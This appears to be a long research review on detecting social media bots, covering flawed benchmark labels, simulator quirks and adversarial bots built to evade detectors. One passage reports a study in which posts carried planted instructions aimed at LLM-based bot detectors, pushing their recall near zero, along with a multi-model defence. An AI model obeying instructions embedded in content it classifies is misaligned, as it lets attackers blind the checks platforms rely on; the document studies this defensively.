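La Gatta et al. (March 2026) analysed an experiment in which bots trained in a simulation and then interacted with real people. The bots used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. The program could make a bot post, follow, like, do nothing or replace a suspended account. The reward increased when the bots gained human followers or moved other accounts' opinions towards the target, with an extra reward for complete conversion, and decreased when a detector suspended a bot. The simulated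 users in training changed their opinions by the averaging rule described above.

The researchers then created 305 accounts on DartPost, a research platform that resembles Twitter, for 225 people and 80 bots. Four campaigns, each with 20 bots, promoted favourable views of the US government's response to COVID-19, a wealth tax, optional public health insurance and the safety of genetically modified food. Each started with five active bots and kept 15 in reserve. A random forest regularly scanned the accounts for bots to suspend.

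The experiment lasted five days. At the end of each day, participants reported the accounts they suspected, without learning whether they were right. Only 86 of the 225 participants were active, and only 32 of those were active every day.

La Gatta et al. compared these reports with detectors trained on older data, then retrained the detectors on accounts from the experiment. BotBuster, one of the detectors, combines separate models for posts, profiles and activity. The random forest is the type of detector that the bots had trained to evade.

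| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports, weighted by reliability | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.645 |
| BotBuster, trained on TwiBot-20 | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.582 | 0.558 |
| Random forest, trained on TwiBot-20 | 0.491 | 0.650 | 0.559 | 0.474 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, examples in the prompt | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.484 | 0.481 |
| Random forest, retrained | 0.739 | 0.708 | 0.723 | 0.719 |
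| Llama 3.1 70B, retrained | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.749 | 0.684 |
| Retrained AI detectors, weighted combination | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 | 0.777 |
| Weighted combination with people's reports | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 | 0.795 |

Bots made up 26% of all accounts but about half of the accounts used to calculate these scores. The scores for people and for both combinations are consistent with a test on 166 accounts, the number of bots plus active participants. Random guessing would therefore be right about half the time, and the detectors trained on older data did little better or slightly worse. Another version of the random forest flagged every account as a bot and still had an F1 of 0.678, higher than the participants' F1.

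Retraining produced the largest improvement, raising Llama's F1 from 0.484 to 0.749. But it required labelled accounts from the same campaigns, which a platform would not have when a campaign began.

Adding people's reports to the AI combination helped much less. Judging by the scores on 166 accounts, the system detected 54 bots with or without the reports, while false alarms fell from 11 to eight. La Gatta et al. report a higher F1 of 0.801 for another hybrid, "Meta Voting", but its stated precision of 0.741 and recall of 0.746 give an F1 of 0.743. If bots made up 2% of accounts and error rates stayed the same, only about 13% of the accounts flagged by even the best hybrid would be bots.

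People and AI agreed barely more than chance would predict, which was a good reason to expect more from combining their judgments. The main problem was that participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the bots. Several reports were better evidence than one. Bots made up 47% of accounts with one report, 63% of those with two and 86% of those with four, although only seven accounts had four. The researchers weighted reports by each participant's actual accuracy, which a platform could learn only by auditing past reports.

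The experiment can't establish how much the bots' adaptation hurt detection, because it had no comparison group of bots that did not adapt and the older detectors were also tested on an unfamiliar platform. Measurements of evasion need to separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of the change in platform.

### Different rules with the same result

Mulahuwaish and colleagues reviewed six agent-based studies and listed weaknesses in five. Apart from Beskow and Carley's model, these were:

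- A 2020 model of malicious behaviour covered only Spain, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, represented communication incompletely, and assumed that new links go mostly to accounts that already have many.
- A 2020 rumour model allowed few kinds of interaction and specified no time period.
- A 2021 model of countermeasures against misinformation had an unrealistic population size, limited data and too little verification.
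- A 2023 model of cybersecurity teams had no empirical validation.

The survey recommends comparing a model's output with real data and adjusting its parameters until the two match. This step is necessary, but a match does not show that the model's rules are correct, because quite different rules can produce the same overall pattern.

Suppose everyone in a large population starts with an opinion of 0.2 and sees one post at 0.8 in each round. In one model, every user moves a tenth of the way towards the post in each round. In another, a random tenth of users adopt the post's position in each round and the rest ignore it. The average opinion in both models is 0.26 after one round and 0.314 after two, and the two averages remain equal in every later round.

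Yet the models give different results for countermeasures. If a platform sends corrections to everyone whose opinion is above 0.5 after the first round, the corrections reach a tenth of the users in the second model and nobody in the first. The modeller can't tell which model is right from data on the average opinion alone, and also needs data on how individuals' opinions change.

LLM agents make this problem harder because their rules are not written down. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimSpark* that strange behaviour in a simulation may reflect the complexity of real people or a poor model. Their system asks agents to explain why they acted or did nothing. This can help researchers find mistakes in the set-up, but an LLM's explanation may not give the real cause of its behaviour.

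### Quirks of the simulator

A detector trained on simulated data may learn to recognise quirks of the simulation instead of the attack. In BotSim, the researchers had collected the human posts beforehand, so bots could reply to people but people could never reply to bots. A graph detector can exploit that difference. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some links to imitate replies from people, the scores of two graph detectors fell at first, then recovered as more links were reversed. They concluded that the lack of replies from people to bots had contributed to the graph methods' high scores.

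Such replies are not always rare on real platforms. In Qiao and colleagues' samples from three real data sets, 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of links went from humans to bots.

The bots' text and profiles may also contain quirks. Qiao and colleagues thought they had disguised both well, but later detectors, described above, recognised the bots almost perfectly from either profiles or text alone. One LLM wrote all the bots' posts from similar instructions, and real operators may not leave the same patterns.

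A simulator can also make detection too hard. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) simulated 100 Telegram channels that discussed the Israel–Gaza and Israel–Iran conflicts, using an LLM to imitate each channel from examples of its real posts. They then created campaigns whose channels spread fictional claims, and inserted these campaigns into both the real posts and the simulation.

One campaign reworded each claim for every channel and posted four claims a day. Among real posts, a detector that compared the meaning of messages separated the campaign from ordinary channels perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. In two simulation runs, its AUC was only 0.61 and 0.58. The simulated campaign channels also posted more unrelated material, which made the campaign harder to detect, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute most of the drop to the simulated ordinary channels. These channels all used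 the same LLM and reacted to the same news, so their posts were about 40 times as similar to one another, on the detector's measure, as those of the real channels.

The simulation also suggested a new kind of false positive. When ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, 15 of them restated its claims in their own words within a day, and the detector flagged 11 of those as members of the campaign. Real channels may be less suggestible than LLM agents, but anyone the campaign persuades will tend to resemble its members.

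### How modellers respond

One response is to set up a model with one body of data and test it on another. *Carthago Delenda Est* (2024) takes its parameters from real data and reproduces patterns from a different data set. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set up their simulation using only posts from March to May 2025 and tested it on June to August, a period that included a war between Iran and Israel. The simulated channels received real posts from state media and officials, but no instruction to react to the war.

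The simulation followed the daily volume of posts about the conflict well, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a simpler model that just increased posting whenever the official channels posted more. But it underestimated the shock of the first day of the war, when simulated volume rose to 2.2 times its previous level and real volume rose to 10.6 times. The simulated text was not realistic either, since a classifier could distinguish simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

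Antonakaki and Ioannidis also found that an LLM does not reliably follow a rate stated in its instructions. Small changes in wording made the share of forwarded messages vary from 2% to 24%, when the real share was about 10%. They solved this by setting the rate from real data and letting the LLM choose which messages to forward. To address the lack of variety among simulated accounts, they recommend using several LLMs, measuring how similar the accounts are, and adjusting the model until it matches reality.

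*Beyond Individual Mimicry* trains detectors on real accounts from TwiBot-22 and tests them on four sets of simulated bots, so the detectors don't learn the simulation's quirks. A low score is still ambiguous, because the simulated bots may be well disguised or may just differ from the Twitter accounts in the training data.

Olejnik and colleagues respond by limiting their claims. Their simulation compares runs that are identical except for the campaign, and it records each step from a post to a change of opinion, so others can inspect the assumptions. This supports statements such as "under these rules, the campaign has a larger effect". To learn whether this holds on a real platform, researchers would have to repeat the comparison under other plausible rules and check the results against observations from real platforms.

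A simpler way to test detectors is to simulate only the campaign and place it among real posts, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did in their other test. This keeps the ordinary accounts' behavior realistic. The labels for the added accounts are certain, but the real posts may contain an undiscovered campaign. If a detector found that campaign, the test would wrongly count it as a false positive.

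## How reliable the labels and benchmark scores are

Researchers who plant a simulated campaign know which accounts belong to it, but somebody has to decide which real accounts are bots. A benchmark score measures how often the detector agrees with those decisions. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a detector that classified every account correctly would score 95%, and one that scored 98% would have to repeat some of the labeling mistakes.

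### Where the labels come from

Researchers get their examples of bots in several ways, and each way misses certain accounts.

| Source of the bot label | How it works | Cases it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Researchers or hired workers read the profile and posts | Bots that fool the readers, and accounts they disagree about |
| Purchase | Researchers buy fake followers from online vendors | Bots that nobody sells, such as a government's own |
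| Self-declaration | Researchers copy a public list such as Botwiki | Every bot that pretends to be a person |
| Suspension | Researchers see which accounts a platform has removed | Bots that the platform missed |
| Takedown | A platform publishes the accounts it attributes to an influence operation | Operations that stayed hidden |

Suspension also adds accounts that don't belong, because platforms suspend people for harassment and other offences that involve no automation.

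Researchers often choose their human examples from people whose identity is easy to confirm, such as celebrities and politicians, who are unusual users. Somebody with 30 followers who posts twice a year probably looks more like a fake follower than a senator does, so a test on senators may understate the false positive rate. One data set from 2013 counted an account as human if it had not posted a known malicious link, which would include any bot that posted only harmless links.

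Labels also go out of date. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues looked at 332 accounts that were labelled human and scored as human by the old version of Botometer, but scored as bots by the new one. They inspected 50 of them and found that most of the labels no longer held. Some accounts had been inactive for years, and others now posted spam or ran on third-party software. The same researchers had built the new version, so a check by outsiders would be more convincing.

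### One question that separates bots from people

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, audited 11 Twitter benchmarks. They found 58 papers that used at least one of the underlying data sets. On each benchmark, they trained a decision tree that classified each account using at most four checks, and compared it with the best published detector for the same data. They then trained a random forest on all but one of the benchmarks and tested it on the one left out.

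The table gives six of the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bots classified correctly and the share of humans classified correctly, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Benchmark | Most questions asked | Tree's accuracy | Shortfall from best published accuracy | Tree's balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy of forest trained on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-17 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
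| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

On cresci-17, checking whether an account has ever posted the word "earthquake" is enough to score 0.98. If it has, the tree classifies it as human. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who had tweeted about an earthquake and asked them for more information. A sensible answer is decent evidence that a person is typing, but this method filled the human class with people who had mentioned earthquakes, which the spambots had little reason to do. The word therefore reveals how the researchers found the account. On a live platform, this test would flag nearly everyone as a bot,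 and a bot could evade it by posting "earthquake" once.

TwiBot-20 allows a different shortcut, checking whether Twitter had verified the account. Its makers began with well-known verified users and worked outwards through their contacts. They automatically counted verified accounts as human. Hired workers labelled the rest, and the makers discarded accounts on which the workers disagreed too much. Classifying accounts by verification alone gives an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.871 for BotRGCN, which uses biographies, posts and follow links.

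In caverlee-2011, the useful feature is the account's creation date. Its makers collected spam accounts over about eight months from December 2009. Such accounts seldom last long, so few of those collected were much older than the project. The tree did worst on rtbust-2019, but this is weak evidence that the data set is harder, because its makers had identified bots by suspicious retweet timing and Hays and colleagues did not have the retweet times.

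Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on each benchmark and tested it on each of the others, and most of the results were no better than guessing. If bots were easy to recognise, as the high scores from simple questions could suggest, these detectors should have worked on the other data sets. The forests used only four counts (followers, accounts followed, posts and lists), but the results were similar when they used every feature that the training and test sets shared. Training on all the other benchmarks together helped little, as the last column shows. The exceptions, including the two cresci sets, either shared accounts with the training data or came from the same research group.

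The audit is also relevant to Botometer's specialist forests, which rely on similarities between data sets, such as one collection of fake followers resembling another. Hays and colleagues trained trees to identify which data set a bot of a given type came from. For two collections of fake followers, a tree with a single split was 97% accurate. For spammers from seven collections, balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with less than 0.15 for guessing. A specialist trained on fake followers from two vendors may therefore fail to detect those from a third.

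### The reply from the makers of the data

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) rejected much of this criticism in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. All six had a stake, since four had helped build cresci-17 and the other two had helped build Botometer.

They object that comparing the simple trees with general-purpose detectors is unfair, because the trees exploit the information that researchers used to select or label the accounts. This is a good reason not to use such a tree on real accounts, and Hays and colleagues say the same. But the benchmark is still flawed, because a neural network trained on cresci-17 can learn the earthquake clue too, and its users would find that much harder to notice.

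The reply also points out that the audit covered only detectors that learn from labelled examples, and that researchers had warned for years that these detectors transfer poorly. Both points are fair. Methods that look for groups without using labels can't pick up a shortcut in training, although researchers still need labels to measure how well these methods work.

Their deeper objection is that nobody can build an unbiased data set. Bots come in botnets, and one operator's accounts resemble each other. A representative sample would require a list of all bots, including those in undiscovered botnets. This explains why the bots in a data set look peculiar, but the earthquake and verification shortcuts come from how researchers chose the *humans*, and researchers can change that.

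### Can people recognise bots?

Hays and colleagues took the existing labels as correct because nobody had better ones. Annotators often agree but may still be wrong. *What is a Social Media Bot?* (2025) cites research in which security students did about as well as random guessing at identifying bots.

Annotators' politics can also bias the labels. Hays and colleagues cite two 2021 studies, by Wischnewski and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, as evidence that people are more likely to believe an account is a bot if they disagree with its opinions. Suppose annotators who share one view label 500 human accounts on each side of a dispute, and wrongly mark 2% of their allies and 10% of their opponents as bots. The data set would contain 10 mislabeled allies and 50 mislabeled opponents. A classifier trained on it may learn to treat the opponents' slogans as a sign of automation. This would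 raise its benchmark score, because the test labels have the same bias. Hiring more annotators with the same opinions would increase agreement without removing the error.

Cresci and colleagues recommend several independent annotators, published criteria, and a score for the degree of automation instead of a yes-or-no label. Such a score would help with accounts run jointly by a person and a program. It would do less to reduce political bias unless the annotators also held different views.

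### The dispute over false positives

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer's third version on accounts they considered clearly human or clearly bots. The humans included 502 American and 516 German politicians, and most of the bots came from Botwiki. They also used a labelled dataset from Botometer's developers and collected scores daily for three months in 2019.

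Botometer separated the American politicians from the bots with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC for the German politicians was only 0.77. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, an estimate of the share on Twitter as a whole, and applied a threshold of 0.76 from an earlier study of election campaigns. Precision was 59% and recall 20% across all the data, compared with 24% and 10% for German politicians and bots.

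The combined figures imply a false positive rate of about 2.4%. If only 2% of accounts were bots, the same error rates would reduce precision to about 14%.

The result also depended on the day. Over the three months, 27% of the Botwiki-type bots and 7% of the German politicians scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others. Two studies that collected scores a week apart could therefore count different numbers of bots among the same accounts.

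Botometer's developers answered that some politicians' accounts were partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged and found one possible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly posted, so too little activity is a better explanation for their flags than hidden automation. The low recall on self-declared bots is less damaging, because these bots may behave quite differently from the deceptive ones that most users of the tool want to find.

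Botometer's fourth version did better on the same accounts, with an F1 of 0.84 on the American politicians and bots and 0.80 on the German politicians and bots, even without Botwiki accounts in its training data. But bots made up about two thirds of each set, so a program that flagged every account would score 0.78 and 0.80. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues found another problem with these sets when they compared Botometer with a rival, tweetbotornot2, which tends to give verified accounts low bot scores. Because 98% of the American politicians and 72% of the German ones were verified, tweetbotornot2 could do well without judging their behaviour.

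In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots and reported finding no bots among them. They concluded that such studies had investigated only Botometer's false positives and other errors.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Gallwitz and Kreil define social bots as automated accounts that malicious actors run to manipulate public opinion, while Cresci and colleagues count any wholly or partly automated account as a bot. If a detector flags an account that automatically posts a news agency's headlines, that is a false positive under the first definition but a correct detection under the second. Cresci and colleagues also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their criteria within the study, for instance by sometimes ignoring suspended accounts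 and sometimes treating them as human. The treatment of suspended accounts matters because they probably include many of the most obvious bots.

These objections weaken the claim that there were no social bots at all, and inspecting the output of one tool can't discredit the whole field. The objections are less effective as a defence of the studies that Gallwitz and Kreil criticised, because a claim of political manipulation needs evidence of deception or malice, which an automation score does not provide.

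Giroux, Gangani and colleagues (2025) note in *Unmasking Social Bots* that detectors often disagree about the same account and don't measure how uncertain their results are. A second detector therefore won't necessarily settle whether a disputed account is a bot.

### Newer data from Bluesky and elsewhere

Most of these arguments concern Twitter before 2023. *Navigating Ambiguities* (Meng, Wang and Peng, 2026) reviews recent research and finds that many studies use detection methods unsuited to the bots they investigate. It sorts bots by intention (benign or malicious), coordination (independent or coordinated) and operation (following fixed rules or generating content). A weather bot is benign, independent and rule-based, whereas the fox8 accounts were malicious, coordinated and generative. A method that searches for coordinated groups should find fox8 more easily than a lone scam bot, even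 if the scam bot does more harm.

Meng and colleagues assembled 4,071 bots and 6,386 humans from Bluesky and compared hand-written rules, classifiers trained on labelled examples, methods that need no labels, and large language models. Each had strengths and weaknesses, and they recommend combining them. Using a current platform addresses the complaint about old data. But 39% of the accounts in the dataset are bots, which is probably a much higher share than on Bluesky as a whole, so precision would be lower in a platform-wide search.

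Papers still report near-perfect scores. *Bots into the Fediverse* reports 97.39% accuracy in sorting accounts from Twitter, Mastodon and Bluesky into four classes, using profile data and text. The score may reflect real differences between the classes. But if one class came mainly from one platform or collection, the model could identify that source from the profiles, as the trees in the 2023 audit did. Testing the model on a platform left out of training would help distinguish these explanations.

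Better data collection can prevent some shortcuts. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, attribute the failures of AI-text detectors on real platforms mainly to a lack of reliable labels. They imitate an attacker who impersonates real users, and pair human messages with AI-generated ones across several languages and platforms. If both messages in a pair cover the same subject, a detector can't use the subject to tell them apart, but it may still learn patterns specific to the models that wrote the AI messages.

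### Takedowns and careless operators

Platform takedown data include only the operations that the platform caught, though their labels look like the most reliable ones because platforms can see login and device records. In an invented example, half of all campaign accounts are careless and half are careful, and the platform catches 80% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. About 89% of the accounts in the takedown data are therefore careless. A detector that finds 90% of careless accounts and 20% of careful ones would have a recall of 82% on this data, 55% on all campaign accounts, and only 33% on the accounts the platform missed, which is usually the figure an outside investigator cares about most.

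The 26 labelled operations used to test coordination detectors were unusually easy to distinguish by timing. Iannucci and colleagues suggest that this may be because platforms missed the accounts that hid better.

The other possible explanation is that the data cover much longer periods for the operations' accounts than for the controls. One of the timing tests scatters an account's posts at random over its active period. Two random posts fall within six hours of each other about 0.1% of the time if that period is a year, and about 10% of the time if it is five days. The same six-hour gap therefore looks far more suspicious between two operation accounts than between two controls. As with the earthquake question, the test may partly detect how researchers gathered the accounts. Iannucci and colleagues call for new benchmarks with more varied strategies.

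### What a sound test requires

The test accounts should come from a later period than the training accounts, but researchers often split one collection at random, which puts members of the same botnet in both halves. Cresci and colleagues warn that the accounts in a data set are usually a few years older than its publication date, so even a new benchmark may represent the bots of an earlier period. The detector should also use only information that will be available when someone applies it.

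Testing on later data is not enough if the same campaign continues, so the researcher should leave whole campaigns out of training and report the result for each. An average can hide the fact that a detector finds one campaign perfectly and misses the next entirely. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend that anyone applying a finished detector to a new subject check a substantial sample of its classifications by hand. If the accounts differ in language or topic, the sample should cover each group. They also advise measuring agreement between the detector and the human checkers with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

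The proportion of bots in a test set should match the proportion expected where the detector will be used, or the researcher should recalculate precision for several plausible proportions. Either way, the test set needs many human accounts. Suppose a detector with 60% recall flags none of 500 humans. Its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), so if 2% of accounts are bots, its precision could be as low as 67%. If it flagged none of 5,000 humans, the lower limit on precision would be about 95%.

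Researchers should also compare every score with that of a simple baseline. The simplest is to flag every account. Another is a decision tree with one to four questions, which can expose a shortcut that a larger model would hide. Researchers who merge several datasets can also train a tree to guess which dataset each human account came from. Hays and colleagues did this with six datasets and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.17 for random guessing. If some datasets contain many more bots than others, a detector can use the same clues to guess the label without learning anything about automation.

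## How attackers adapt and how far accuracy falls

When a platform removes the accounts a detector flags, the malicious accounts that remain are those least like the detector's training data. Operators can see which of their accounts survive and copy them.

An operator can lower a detector's recall without knowing how it works, by copying the bots that survive. Suppose the operator starts with 1,000 bots, 800 crude and 200 careful, and the detector catches 90% of the crude ones and 20% of the careful ones. Its recall is 76%, leaving 80 crude bots and 160 careful ones. If the operator replaces the lost bots in those proportions, recall on the replacements is 43%. If the next batch matches the mix of replacements that survive, recall on that batch is 24%.

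### Three waves of bots

Cresci traces this cycle through three waves of Twitter bots. First-wave bots, common until about 2011, had bare profiles, few contacts and obvious signs of automation. Second-wave bots had detailed profiles and no longer repeated the same message. They often followed one another to look popular, which made their botnets easy to pick out in a graph. Third-wave bots spread from 2016 and evaded the classifier that Chao Yang and colleagues had built for the second wave. They used stolen names and photographs, had many real friends, and scattered a few malicious posts among many neutral ones.

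A 2017 study of these "social spambots" found that platforms and people missed most of them too. Platforms had removed 5% of the newer bots, compared with 60% of older ones. Hundreds of tech-savvy volunteers recognised 24% of the newer bots and 91% of the older ones. Platforms had probably had more time to find the older accounts, which would explain some of the difference in removal rates but not the difference in how many the volunteers recognised.

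Cresci's explanation is that the newer bots resembled people more than they resembled earlier bots. He also blames researchers' practice of starting on a new detector only after somebody has noticed a new kind of bot, which leaves operators largely free to act while the detector is designed, built and deployed. From 2018, some researchers tried to shorten this delay by creating the next generation of bots themselves and testing existing detectors on them.

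Their experiments cover three kinds of adaptation: changing an account's own features, changing its links, and spreading out a campaign so that no group of accounts looks synchronised. Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, also mentions moving to other communication channels, which a test on one platform's data can't measure.

### Changing what an account posts

Text is the easiest feature to change. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called EvoBot to write posts that a detector would classify as human. They first trained it to imitate real users from TwiBot-22. Over four further rounds, they trained it on feedback from the detector and retrained the detector each time. They did not change the bots' profiles or links. Attackers would not usually have access to the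 detector's exact scores, which were used to train EvoBot.

Averaged over all versions of the detector, F1 fell from 0.770 against the first EvoBot to 0.452 against the last. A more realistic comparison tests each detector against the EvoBot version that came after the one it had trained on. In successive rounds, F1 was then 0.851, 0.792, 0.652, 0.558 and 0.550 (the first detector had trained only on the original data). Retraining every round therefore did not keep up with EvoBot, although the decline had almost stopped by the end.

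The reported fall exaggerates the attack's effect, however, because most of it reflects how easy EvoBot's first version was to recognise. The original detector had an F1 of only 0.424 on the real bots in the data set and 0.393 against the final EvoBot, a difference smaller than the variation between communities. Post length was still a clue to the final version, whose posts averaged 176 characters, compared with 94 for people's posts.

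Detectors built on language models have a further weakness, because the posts they read may contain instructions aimed at them. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, tested two families of attacks on such detectors, using 1,000 bots and 1,000 people from TwiBot-20. The attacker could see a detector's answers but not its internal workings. In one family, another model rewrote the bots' posts to sound more legitimate. In the other, the posts included instructions to the detector.

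The table shows the attack from each family that did the most damage on average. Recall for the attacked versions is calculated from accuracy, assuming the detectors classified the human accounts as they did before the attack.

| Posts | Gemma 7B, accuracy | Gemma 7B, recall | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.893 | 87% | 0.908 | 99% |
| Rewritten | 0.573 | about 23% | 0.810 | about 80% |
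| With planted instructions | 0.461 | about 0% | 0.421 | about 2% |

At an accuracy of 0.42, Llama missed nearly every bot, and almost all of its correct answers were about people. The rewriting result for Llama is less certain, because its accuracy also fell when Orenstein and Birman repeated the test without any attack about six months later. It dropped about six points, to 0.849, compared with ten points under rewriting. Gemma's accuracy had dropped to 0.795 in the repeat test. Both are small models by current standards, and larger ones may resist attacks better.

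Warning a single model that posts might be manipulated did little against rewriting. Llama performed about the same, and Gemma usually did worse. Orenstein and Birman's main defence, LSABRE, combines the decisions of several models and kept about 86% accuracy under attack, with a false positive rate of about 13%. On evenly balanced data, those figures imply a recall of about 85%. If 2% of accounts were bots, about 12% of the accounts it flagged would be bots. Orenstein and Birman also designed LSABRE with these two families of attack in mind, so its accuracy here is weak evidence of how it would perform against other kinds.

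In *Adversarial Botometer*, Najari, Rafiei and colleagues (2024) set a text generator against a text detector and let the generator learn from the detector's feedback. They report that the generator improved faster than the detector. They published training curves and score distributions but not accuracy before and after the attack, so readers can't tell how much detection worsened.

A second test in the same paper placed human posts among the bot examples to imitate bots that repost other people's words. A detector trained on commercial bots performed worst on this test, and one trained on political bots performed best. Sample size may explain the difference, since the collection held 430 tweets by commercial bots and 3,810 by political ones. Najari and colleagues also describe the commercial detector as the weakest on generated posts, which is odd because it was the most likely to classify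 them correctly as the work of bots.

### Training on generated bots

The obvious defense against these attacks is to add the artificial bots to the detector's training data. Kong and colleagues added EvoBot's posts and tested the retrained detector on real bots. Its F1 on the original data rose from 0.424 to 0.561.

Averaging all five detectors, the original and one from each round, produced the score of 0.561, while the newest detector alone reached only 0.457. A team that retrains regularly thus has a reason to keep its old models, because old kinds of bot don't disappear when a new one arrives. The cause of the gain is unclear, however, because the paper's main comparison does not include an average of five detectors trained only on the original posts. Such an average might have improved the score without any generated bots.

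On two data sets not used in training, F1 rose from 0.148 to 0.285 (cresci-2015) and from 0.237 to 0.343 (TwiBot-20), but both detectors remained nearly useless there. The improved detector was 44% accurate on cresci-2015, whereas flagging every account as a bot would have been about 63% accurate, since bots make up about that share of the labelled accounts.

In *CALEB*, Dialektakis, Dimitriadis and Vakali (2022) ran a fairer test of whether training on generated bots helps a detector catch real bots that appear later. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates examples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generated examples were lists of feature values, not actual posts or profiles. The researchers added two of them for each real example in the caverlee-2011 collection, trained a random forest, and tested it on three newer collections.

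| Test data | Accuracy, 2011 data only | Accuracy, generated examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Gilani, 2017 | 59.3% | 61.3% |
| Varol, 2017 | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| Cresci stock data, 2018 | 57.1% | 62.8% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 10% is the relative improvement in the last row. In percentage points, the gains are 2.0, 1.5 and 5.7. These are small, but they were measured on real bots that the generator had never seen. Adding near-copies of the old examples instead, using a standard method called ADASYN, lowered accuracy on two of the three collections, so the variety of the invented bots probably helped. Still, the collections differ in much more than age, and caverlee-2011 has the creation-date shortcut described earlier.

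Dialektakis and colleagues also tested the forest on generated bots. When trained only on real data, it had an F1 below 0.5 on a test set that included them. The forest did best when its training and test data contained bots from the same generator, but testing that way mostly measures resistance to an attack the defender already has. The gain of a few points on later, real bots is a better guide to how useful this defence is.

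Combining different kinds of evidence helps more directly when the attacker has changed only one kind, as in Qian and colleagues' test with borrowed human posts. But an attacker can change several at once, including the links.

### Changing an account's links

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RoBCtrl*, trained a program to mislead graph neural networks by choosing new links for a set of bots, including 50 accounts that it generated. They trained it against a substitute detector, since the attacker did not know which one it would face. The attacker did know the graph and the accounts' features, which is a lot for an outsider to know.

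The researchers attacked six detectors. The table shows two: APPNP, which spreads its predictions along the links, and GraphSAGE, which uses a sample of each account's neighbours.

| Data set | Links per account | Links added | APPNP accuracy | GraphSAGE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 1.0 | about 9,100 | 76% → 65% | 85% → 84% |
| cresci-2015 | 2.7 | about 2,100 | 95% → 49% | 95% → 57% |
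| MGTAB | 167 | about 6,000 | 84% → 77% | 86% → 83% |

Graph density made the greatest difference. Although MGTAB received almost three times as many extra links as cresci-2015, its detectors lost only 0.2 to 6.6 points, compared with 29 to 49 on cresci-2015. One false link can greatly change the average of an account's neighbours when the account has three links, but has little effect when it has 167. A platform that sees all its users' links should therefore be harder to fool this way than an outside researcher with a sparse sample.

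One of the six detectors, a graph attention network, started at 73% accuracy on MGTAB, the same score as labeling every account human. It lost less than a point because its accuracy had little room to fall. GraphSAGE's sampling, which Yang and colleagues credit for its resistance on TwiBot-20, did not protect it on cresci-2015. Adding random links there lowered its accuracy by six points, so most of the damage came from the attack's choice of links.

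An operator may need very few accounts to help one bot escape detection. In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang (2023) added new accounts around existing bots in cresci-2015 and TwiBot-22 without knowing anything about the detector. More than 73% of the attacks succeeded against four kinds of graph neural network, and the detectors flagged fewer than 13% of the new accounts. But both graphs were sparse, which made them easier to disturb than denser ones.

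*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (May 2026) presents GraphMind, a system that builds a whole botnet with a human-like network. Graph detectors could easily spot earlier simulated botnets because most of the bots were isolated, with fewer than 2% of pairs connected by any chain of follows. In GraphMind's network of 1,000 bots, 90% of pairs were within six steps of each other, and the average distance was 4.77 steps, compared with 4.7 among people. The bots' language models were trained on chains of follows between real users in the TwiBot-22 dataset. The detectors were trained on the same dataset, but the language models received no feedback from them.

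The researchers mixed the bots with 1,000 human accounts and removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These are the F1 scores with the smaller of two language models:

| Version of the botnet | S-HGN | BotRGCN | RGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.802 | 0.834 | 0.810 |
| Human-like follow links | 0.695 | 0.742 | 0.731 |
| Human-like links and varied interactions | 0.605 | 0.676 | 0.658 |

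This is the paper's most useful comparison because only the disguise changes. The paper also compares GraphMind with older datasets, but the share of bots differs between them. BotRGCN's F1 was lower on TwiBot-22 (0.584) than on GraphMind, mainly because bots make up a much smaller share of TwiBot-22. Flagging every account in the GraphMind test as a bot would give an F1 of 0.667, about the same as BotRGCN's, although BotRGCN's accuracy of 72% shows that it still separated many bots from people. The scores for profile-based detectors are doubtful because they are almost identical to those given for EvoBot.

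As the paper describes it, the bots got their human-like network by following one another, which an operator can arrange without any real person's agreement. A trust ranking that starts from known real users might still place such a botnet near the bottom, however natural its internal connections look. The paper does not test such a ranking or retraining on GraphMind's bots.

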